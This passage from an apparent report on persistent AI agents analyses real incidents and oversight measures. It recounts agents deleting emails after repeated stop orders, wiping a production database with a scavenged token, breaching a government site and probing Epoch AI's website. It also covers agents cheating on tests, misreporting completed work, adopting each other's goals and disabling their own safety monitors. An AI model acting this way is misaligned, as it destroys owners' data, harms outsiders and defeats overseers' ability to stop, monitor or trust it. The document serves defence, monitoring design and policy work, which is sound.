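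The paper's analysis of eleven real attacks supports its case for enforcement outside the model, but also shows that checking actions individually isn't enough. In all eleven, information went somewhere it shouldn't have, but only three involved requests that escaped a check. Tracking information through an agent is difficult because the model mixes everything it reads, so a sentence it writes may draw on both a public web page and a private contract.

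The main objection to firm limits is that they prevent the open-ended work that makes these agents useful. The paper concedes much of this. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its purpose from a conversation, and that purpose can change during the work. Turning a plain-language request into precise permissions is still an open research problem.

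CapScope's results suggest that predicting permissions in advance rarely makes a job fail when the job is clear. Only two of its 75 repairs failed because the initial prediction left out a necessary permission. But these were small bugs in small projects, where a list of file names gives a lot of information about what the job needs. A dot that notices an unexpected bill has no request from which to predict the permissions it needs. Hossen's check has the same difficulty with the request "complete any pending setup tasks". It would refuse an honest address from the guide as well as an attacker's, so the user would have to ask again and name the address.

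Limits can also fail because people remove them. If an agent stops for every harmless command, its user may switch it to Full Access, which gives less protection than looser limits would have. Firm rules are therefore most useful where they rarely interrupt useful work and the action is hard to undo.

Sending a file to a new outside address fits that description well. The launch agent could read widely and draft the email without asking. The harness would then stop it once and show the manager the full address and the attachment, taken from the tool call rather than the agent's summary. Later versions of the schedule could go to the same address without another prompt until launch day, but the approval wouldn't cover sending the budget.

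## Agents that overstep, and how they are watched, stopped and reversed

Some of the best-known accidents with agents involved no attacker. The owner gave an ordinary instruction, and the agent did something the owner had forbidden or hadn't thought to forbid. Filters for hostile text can't prevent this kind of harm.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

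The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. The summary omitted her instruction to wait, so the agent kept its task and its access without that limit. The test inbox couldn't have exposed this fault because it was too small to trigger compaction.

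At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept deleting, which compaction doesn't explain. She ran to the Mac mini where it was running, and she later told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on the machine, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports. Yue had tried to prevent this sort of behaviour by removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

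Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists an attempt to delete emails. The coverage doesn't establish whether Yue recovered any emails.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor was using Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

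The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live data. One request removed the production database and the backups stored with it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane blames Railway's design as well as the agent.

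PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which left its customers without current reservations for the weekend, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The data came from off-site backups that Railway kept for disasters.

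Nobody gave the agent permission to touch the live database, but nothing prevented it. A list of the tools and accounts PocketOS intended the agent to use would have looked safe, because the dangerous token wasn't on it. Companies that use coding agents therefore also need to search the agent's files for credentials and replace any that can do more than their purpose requires.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that a harness could have prevented both deletions. In Lambert's assistant, the model can queue an action that changes something but can't run it. The harness runs the action exactly as displayed, and only if the user confirms it within ten minutes. This would very probably have saved Yue's emails, because the confirmation rule would have been in software that compaction can't alter. The app groups up to six identical calls in one confirmation prompt,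 so 200 deletions would have taken at least 34 prompts, but the first would have alerted her.

The argument is weaker for PocketOS. Coding agents run many commands through one general tool, and if the harness asked for approval of every command, people would stop reading the prompts. Lambert's assistant also can't change anything in the background, which removes much of the reason for having a persistent agent.

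### An impossible task

Agents can also do harm by not giving up. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 during a safety evaluation by Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

*Where the check lives* describes Epoch's report of forty agents that were given an impossible task and told never to stop or conclude that it was impossible. In three hours they produced 487 messages and made 36,411 calls to a decoy service, or about 900 calls per agent, one every twelve seconds. Epoch found that the agents accessed no private data, so it had nothing to restore.

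The evaluators chose an extreme instruction, but owners often give milder versions of it, such as "keep trying until you get us a table". A person would eventually decide that the restaurant was full, but a persistent agent that wakes on a timer may keep trying for weeks, and may start to try things the owner would never have approved. It helps to give the job a failure condition, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, and to have the harness enforce it. OpenAI is also changing its training so that agents stop when a task is broken or impossible, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

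*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another evaluation, a cyber test in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, so they are a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would do the same.

### How often agents cheat in tests

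Individual accidents don't show how common such behaviour is, but the security company Gray Swan has measured something close to it, called reward hacking. This is when an agent meets the literal target in a way that defeats the purpose, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public in December 2026, includes results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the scores.

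| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped its task even though it followed none of the planted text in APEX-Harm. Resistance to prompt injection evidently doesn't make an agent respect the limits of its task, so buyers should look for measurements of both.

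Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models. But an owner whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than other owners. Small gaps near the top of the table are therefore much less informative than the gap between the top and the bottom.

Some of the scenarios are close to ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An office agent could easily make the same mistake when asked to tidy a shared drive or get an inbox down to zero, because the goal is a number that it can reach by removing things somebody needs.

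An owner still can't tell from the percentages how often an office agent will misbehave. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, and many errands offer no tempting shortcut. But a persistent agent, unlike one in a test scenario, may face the same temptation every day for a year. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the test is.

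In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. Some evidence for this comes from research that Anthropic published in August, which InternetUA mentions. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. The tasks were hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to find, so the rates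 are weak evidence about office work, but the result is still a reason for owners not to rely on a strict rule alone.

### Agents that copy one another

Companies increasingly run several agents in the same channels and files, where one agent can adopt another's bad idea as a goal. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to try to fool the program that scored a cybersecurity test. Semafor reports that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's investigation found that agents sometimes adopted goals from one another, according to eSecurity Planet.

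If goals can spread this way, refusing a bad action may not be enough, because other agents may still read the attempt in a shared conversation. Removing it from the conversation might help, but this would also hide it from people in the channel unless the company kept a separate record.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two colleagues' personal agents that only exchange calendar invitations have much less opportunity to copy each other. A lead agent and its helpers are more like the agents in the attack, particularly if they all read the same notes on how earlier jobs went.

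### What companies have disclosed

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. The published cases are a small selection. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September.

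The three numbers measure different things. An episode under examination may turn out to be trivial, and a published case is one that a company noticed, understood and chose to describe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, which evaluates AI models, grades each incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it. METR warns that it relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. News of an incident can also come late. The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

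Nobody can calculate an accident rate for commercial agents from these lists, because they don't include the number of jobs that went well, and because a company that looks harder will find more cases.

### What a useful record holds

After an accident, the owner needs to find out what the agent did and why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a method for investigating accidents that separates the unsafe act from the conditions that led to it. At PocketOS, the unsafe act was the deletion, and the conditions included a token that worked for everything, a cloud service that required no confirmation, and backups stored in the same place as the data. A log containing only the final request would have left out most of this.

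As a simpler case, suppose the launch agent moves the launch from the 14th to the 21st after the designer's message, and the manager wants to know whether it should have.

| Entry | What it would contain | What the manager can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The instruction, its time and the account that sent it | Whether anyone asked for this |
| Content read | The designer's message, in the version the agent read | What the agent relied on |
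| Action | The exact call to the calendar, with the old and new dates | What the agent did |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and what the prompt displayed | Whether a person agreed to this particular change |
| Resulting state | The event as the calendar returned it afterwards | Whether the change took effect |

The version matters because people edit their messages. If the designer later changes "probably" to "definitely", the agent's decision will look better than it was. The last entry matters because a call can fail or do more than the agent intended, such as notifying every guest.

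The harness should write these entries and store them where the agent can't change them. An OpenClaw agent without a sandbox can reach its own logs, so it could delete the evidence while clearing disk space, without intending to hide it.

A full record also becomes a second copy of everything private that the agent has read. One compromise is to store a link to each document along with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. The owner can then check whether the document has changed since the agent read it. But if somebody deletes the document, the owner can't recover the text from the fingerprint. Companies will probably want full copies for payments and messages to outsiders, but can use fingerprints for routine reading.

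### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Asking the agent what happened is no substitute for checking the record. When asked, Cursor's agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. Yue's agent told her, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

A model writes these answers as it writes any other reply, from whatever text is in its context, even though they sound like testimony. If compaction has removed an instruction, the model can't report how it interpreted that instruction. An angry question also encourages an apology, whether or not the apology identifies the right cause. A promise in a chat has no effect on later sessions unless the agent saves it or the owner changes the harness.

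Agents also leave things out when describing their work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash made a more ordinary mistake when it reported that a deletion had worked, though it hadn't.

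Summaries are still useful for reviewing a day's work quickly. An agent might report that it moved three meetings and link to each calendar entry, so the owner can check the entries instead of relying on the summary. This check will miss some omissions. If the agent also moved a fourth meeting and didn't mention it, the three links would still be correct, and the owner would need a list of actions from the harness to find the fourth.

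### What owners and administrators can see

According to Keverenge, dots have an Activity View that lets owners watch ongoing work and redirect it. An owner who is watching may notice within a minute that a dot has misunderstood a request for a slide deck, and correct it. But people hand work to persistent agents largely so that they don't have to watch, and a live view can't help an owner who is asleep when the agent goes wrong.

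Company administrators need to know about many agents at once. They can turn Dots off for an Enterprise workspace, but access is now on by default, so an administrator who wants to review the product first has to turn it off before employees start using it.

Muse is harder for companies to follow. It gives each user an audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. But Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, found no equivalent for employers. Neither Meta's launch documents nor the consumer version VentureBeat tested offered any of the following:

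- a way to export the audit trail to the system where a security team collects its logs;
- a console for administrators;
- a link to data-loss prevention, the software that companies use to detect confidential files on their way out.

The way Muse connects to services adds to the gap. Some companies monitor the permissions that employees grant through OAuth. But an employee can instead give Muse an API key, a code that a service issues to give software access. This creates no OAuth grant, so a tool that checks only for grants won't find the connection. Columbus recommends checking the service's audit trail and its log of new keys.

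VentureBeat tested how quickly such a connection becomes active by linking Muse to a live Google Sheet and asking it to add some data, which took nine seconds. The test used a personal account with no company systems attached, so it doesn't show that Muse can get past a company's controls. Muse is a consumer product, and Meta never presented it as something for an employer to manage. But employees can install it without asking, and their employer may first hear of it after an accident.

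### One harmful action in 10,000

Even if an agent's records are perfect, people can't read all of them. A company may therefore use a monitor, which is a program or model that checks the records and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will raise about 100 false alerts. If it catches 90% of harmful actions, the chance that any given alert is real is less than 1%. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours checking them all, and there would still be a 10% chance that the monitor had missed the harmful action.

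| False-alarm rate | False alerts in 10,000 actions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in every row. This is optimistic, because a less sensitive monitor usually misses more of them, as happened with the second pass of Anthropic's action checker.

A better approach is to monitor only the actions that are hard to undo. Suppose there are 200 of these among the 10,000, including the harmful one. With the same 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises about two false alerts, and nearly a third of its alerts are real. It will miss any mistakes in the other 9,800 actions, but somebody can reverse those later.

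Some harm is easier to detect in a group of actions than in any one of them. Deleting an email is normal, so a monitor that checked Yue's deletions one by one might have allowed them all. A rule that pauses the agent after, say, 20 deletions in ten minutes would have caught the problem early, and it needs only a counter. It would occasionally interrupt an agent that is clearing out old newsletters at its owner's request, but that seems a minor drawback.

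Companies also use AI to read the records. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent six days on site with roughly 1,300 transcripts, about as much text as 10,000 novels. Semafor reports that they used AI for the analysis, at a cost equivalent to $400,000. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the AI analysts repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. They were still the only practical way to get through that much material. Reviewers can limit the effect of these errors by having the AI point to passages and reading those passages themselves, though this won't reveal passages the AI missed.

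Monitoring has also proved unreliable at the companies that build agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring (Digital Journal, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). A METR review also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents.

### Stopping an agent

Yue tried to stop an agent in the most natural way, by telling it to stop. A message is just more text for the model, so it works only if the harness delivers it before the next tool call and the model obeys it. That is fine for changing the font on a slide, but an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the model's judgement when that judgement has just failed.

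A stop control in the harness is more reliable than telling the model to stop, because it ends the run whatever the model decides. But the owner has to be able to reach it. Yue was on her phone while the processes were running on her Mac mini. An agent in the cloud poses a different problem, because closing the laptop doesn't stop it.

Ending an agent's current run may not end the job. OpenClaw's timer, for example, may restart the agent, which could then resume the same work from its notes. The owner also has to pause the timer, cancel any scheduled jobs and stop any helper agents that are still working. Shutting down the agent's computer stops all of these only if they all run on it.

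Withdrawing an agent's access limits what it can do even while it is still running. If the owner disconnects it at the mail provider, for example, it can't delete any more mail. This is often the best choice when the owner doesn't know what the agent is doing or can't reach its computer. The owner has to repeat the step for every service, though, and tokens that the agent passed to helpers may stay valid for a while. Changing a password may not help if the agent is using a separate key. At PocketOS, the token the agent found would still have worked after the company removed the accounts it had meant the agent to use.

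None of this would have been fast enough for PocketOS, where the agent did its damage in nine seconds with one request. Stopping an agent helps when harm builds up over many actions, such as 200 deletions or 36,411 calls, but a single destructive action needs a limit set beforehand or a way to reverse it afterwards.

A sudden stop can also leave work half done. If the manager stops the launch agent after it has updated the calendar but before it has updated the document, the two will show different launch dates. The manager then needs the record of actions to decide whether to finish the change or reverse it.

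### Undoing what it did

Whether an action is reversible depends less on the agent than on the service where it happened and on who has seen the result.

| Action | Usual way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a shared document | Restore an earlier version | Decisions that people made from the wrong version |
| Deleting emails or files | Recover them from the bin or a backup | Gaps, if the backup is old |
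| Moving a meeting | Move it back and tell the guests | Travel that someone has already changed |
| Buying something | Cancel or return it | Fees, or a seller who refuses a refund |
| Revealing a password | Change it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Sending private information to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge, and any copies |

No backup helps with the last row. Losses can also remain after data is restored. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent a weekend without the reservations they needed.

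After that accident, Railway extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data. During that time it can still restore what a customer, or a customer's agent, has deleted. Unlike an approval prompt, a delay requires no attention from the owner when the deletion was right. It has to cover every way of deleting data, including requests from software, and the agent must not be able to skip it. A delay also keeps data that someone urgently wants to destroy, such as a file uploaded by mistake, on the provider's computers for two more days.

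The same idea could work for outgoing messages. A harness might hold an agent's emails to new addresses for ten minutes and notify the owner, who could cancel any that looked wrong. A sleeping owner would miss the notice, so overnight the harness could keep these emails as drafts until morning. Most of an agent's correspondence can wait that long, and the owner could approve recipients in advance for the rest.

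Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. PocketOS lost its recent backups because a single permission covered both the data and the copies. Owners should also test a backup before relying on it, or they may not find out how old it is until they need it.

The agent has to lose its access before the owner restores anything. If it still has access to the mailbox, it may treat 200 restored emails as new clutter and delete them again. The agent shouldn't get its access back until the owner has found out which instruction, file or permission caused the deletion.

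## Who answers for what an agent does

Once the data is restored, people still have to decide who should pay for the damage. That depends on attribution (which agent acted, and for whom), responsibility (who had a duty to prevent the harm) and liability (who must pay compensation or face a penalty).

Suppose the launch agent treats the designer's "probably slip to the 21st" as a decision and moves the event. The calendar notifies a freelance photographer, who turns down a $900 job to keep the 21st free. The launch then goes ahead on the 14th. If the agent uses the manager's login, the calendar's log shows only that the manager moved the event. The manager blames the agent, and the agent's provider replies that the manager may have done it by hand. Until someone establishes who moved the event, nobody can tell whether the cause was a careless instruction, a misreading by the model or access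 that the company should never have granted, and therefore who should bear the $900 loss.

A token that identifies both the agent and the manager would establish who sent the message, but not who is responsible for it. The photographer is still in a fairly good position, because the company will usually have to answer for a message in its name, whether a person or an agent sent it. Someone with no connection to the company may not know that an agent was involved.

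### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then took public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

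| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
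| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the later documents put it on 19 June.

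The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the government's own handling took nine. A duty to report quickly after discovery could have removed most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

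OpenAI said it had waited so that it could investigate and give the government a full account. That is a reasonable aim, but the site remained vulnerable in the meantime, and a two-line warning in August would have let the agency fix it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that an email to a generic address was an unacceptable way to report a breach. In November, Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

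The official inquiry also found fault on both sides. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure whether an unintended breach was something new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

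The Australian government relied entirely on OpenAI to learn who was behind the breach, though OpenAI had the most to lose by disclosing it. Its security agencies hadn't detected the breach, and Services Australia had no login to trace because the agent had broken in without an account or password. OpenAI hasn't always been as forthcoming. According to Nolan (2026), it confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI confirmed its agents' role five days after the victim had announced the attack.

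Responsibility is unusually clear in the Medicare case. OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and set its task, so no customer or employer shares the blame. After the Hugging Face attack, an expert quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026) said that institutions must not use "the AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility.

Liability is much less clear. Australia's main federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and no published evidence contradicts this. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how existing criminal and privacy laws may apply to access by AI, but no Australian court has ruled on the question. In September, Albanese said the inquiry would consider criminal charges. When a reporter asked him in November whether OpenAI had avoided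 charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

### Australia's proposed rules

On 10 November the Australian government announced a regulator for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development through deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans to legislate in 2027, so these requirements are not yet binding.

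The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One asks it only to "consider options to reform the criminal law", so accepting it doesn't create a new crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

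The offence would solve the problem of intent, because prosecutors would have to show only that OpenAI had left out a reasonable precaution, not that anyone there wanted the Medicare data. Australia already uses this approach for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. A court might ask why an agent without the usual safeguards had live access to the internet. OpenAI has since blocked that access in the research environments concerned and serves saved copies of web pages instead, so the precaution was evidently possible. But adopting a precaution after an accident doesn't prove that it was unreasonable not to have it before.

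The proposals would have less effect on ordinary persistent agents. If a dot broke into a website while working for a customer, OpenAI might be able to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The customer didn't develop the model, and someone who runs OpenClaw with a freely available model isn't a frontier AI company.

The threat of punishment can also discourage disclosure. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of billions of runs. It might have been slower to search if every discovery could lead to a prosecution. The review calls for both close cooperation with AI companies, including staff exchanges, and "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct. Those aims are easier to combine if a company fares worse by hiding an incident than by reporting it.

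### Contracts made by agents

In the United States, an electronic agent can form a valid contract even if no individual knew of its actions or the terms. This rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person's review, which describes an AI agent buying a television quite well.

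The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also bars anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statutes therefore make clear that an agent's purchase can be valid but leave open when it counts as the owner's.

If an owner authorises a dot to spend $500 and it agrees to pay $800, lawyers can argue by analogy with human agents about whether the owner is bound. Under the rule of apparent authority, a shop can often enforce a deal if the buyer's own conduct made the agent's authority look real, and handing over a login and a saved card might do that. But American agency law requires an agent to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This may bind the owner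 even more tightly, because the owner could not argue that an instrument exceeded its authority, as they could with a human agent. Courts have not settled which approach to apply to an AI agent that interprets a vague request.

The model law's protection against mistakes doesn't help much when an owner's own agent makes the mistake, because the owner hasn't obviously made an "error". The protection lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it. It was meant for people who mistype an order on a shop's website.

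The best-known decision on what an automated system tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the website said otherwise, and Air Canada refused the claim. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal described this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

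Lawyers often cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. It was a small-claims tribunal decision that doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot gave information but took no action, and the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care. The analogy is fairly strong for the photographer, who has a similar relationship with the launch company, but weaker for a stranger whom an agent falsely accuses.

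### Whose access it is

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raises the question of who enters a website when an agent does so for its user. Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon through its users' accounts. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary browser, and it obtained an injunction barring the agent from its site while the lawsuit continued.

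The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in arguing that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September, it left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

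The ruling concerns only Amazon's chances on one kind of claim, and the case isn't over. It doesn't decide whether users are liable for what their agents do on a site, or whether a shop can rely on its terms of use. A provider might still cite it to argue that the user is the one acting. That argument is sound when somebody asks an agent to buy a particular item from Amazon, but much less convincing for Jack Luo, whose OpenClaw agent chose the dating site itself. By the same reasoning, OpenAI was the one acting in the Medicare breach, because it was both the provider and the user.

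### European duties for employers and makers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. An employer whose agents answer customers is a deployer. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so it doesn't cover someone whose dot looks for a cheaper internet deal.

Most of the deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. For these systems, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, tell workers about it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An agent that keeps a launch schedule current isn't high-risk, but it may well become high-risk, without any change to its software, if a manager asks it to rank applications for a job on the launch team.

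These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so an employer has to check the amended timetable before relying on either date. The Act also requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that emails the photographer should therefore identify itself as AI.

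Under the EU's new product liability directive, a maker must pay compensation if a defect in its product causes certain kinds of harm, even if it took reasonable care. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An agent already on sale may come under the new rules once a later version counts as a new or substantially modified product.

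| Harm to an outsider | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Loss of private photographs or other personal files | Yes |
| Loss of files used for work | No |
| The photographer's $900 | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Disclosure of a private email | Not by itself, though privacy law may apply |

Many accidents with office agents fall into the last three rows. For instance, PocketOS couldn't have used the directive to claim for its database, and its customers' lost reservations were financial losses.

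The directive is stronger where it does apply. The injured person needn't have bought the agent or agreed to its terms. If that person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep logs, because a missing record can count against them. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, so OpenClaw's volunteers would probably be safe, but a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would not.

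No court has yet decided when an agent is defective under these rules. A model that resists 99.6% of attacks will sometimes fail, and one failure doesn't prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Lawyers will probably compare the agent with competing products, so published test results could become important evidence.

### Terms and warnings

Providers use their terms to limit what they owe customers. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which applied outside Europe, capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. For a Plus subscriber who paid $20 a month, the cap would be $240. The terms also required business customers to cover OpenAI's losses from third parties' claims over their use of the service. If the photographer sued OpenAI, the launch company might have to cover OpenAI's losses.

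A liability cap in a contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. Neither the photographer nor Services Australia accepted OpenAI's terms. Consumer law may also override such caps, and makers can't use a contract to exclude liability for harms covered by the European directive.

When Anthropic tells people to keep computer use out of banking apps, a customer who ignores the warning will find it harder to blame Anthropic. That seems fair because the instruction is specific and people can follow it. It seems less fair when the warning is only that an agent can make mistakes, since the customer can do nothing about that except watch the agent constantly. Neither kind of warning reaches third parties whom the agent harms. According to the introductory text of the European directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

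### Should the user, the employer or the provider pay?

**Users** choose the agent's goal, grant its access and get the benefit, and only they know what they really wanted. If they never had to answer for the results, they would have little reason to set a spending limit or read an approval prompt. But they can't inspect the model or harness, and even professional testers approved most of the dangerous requests in the experiment with planted commands. Users with little money also can't pay for serious harm.

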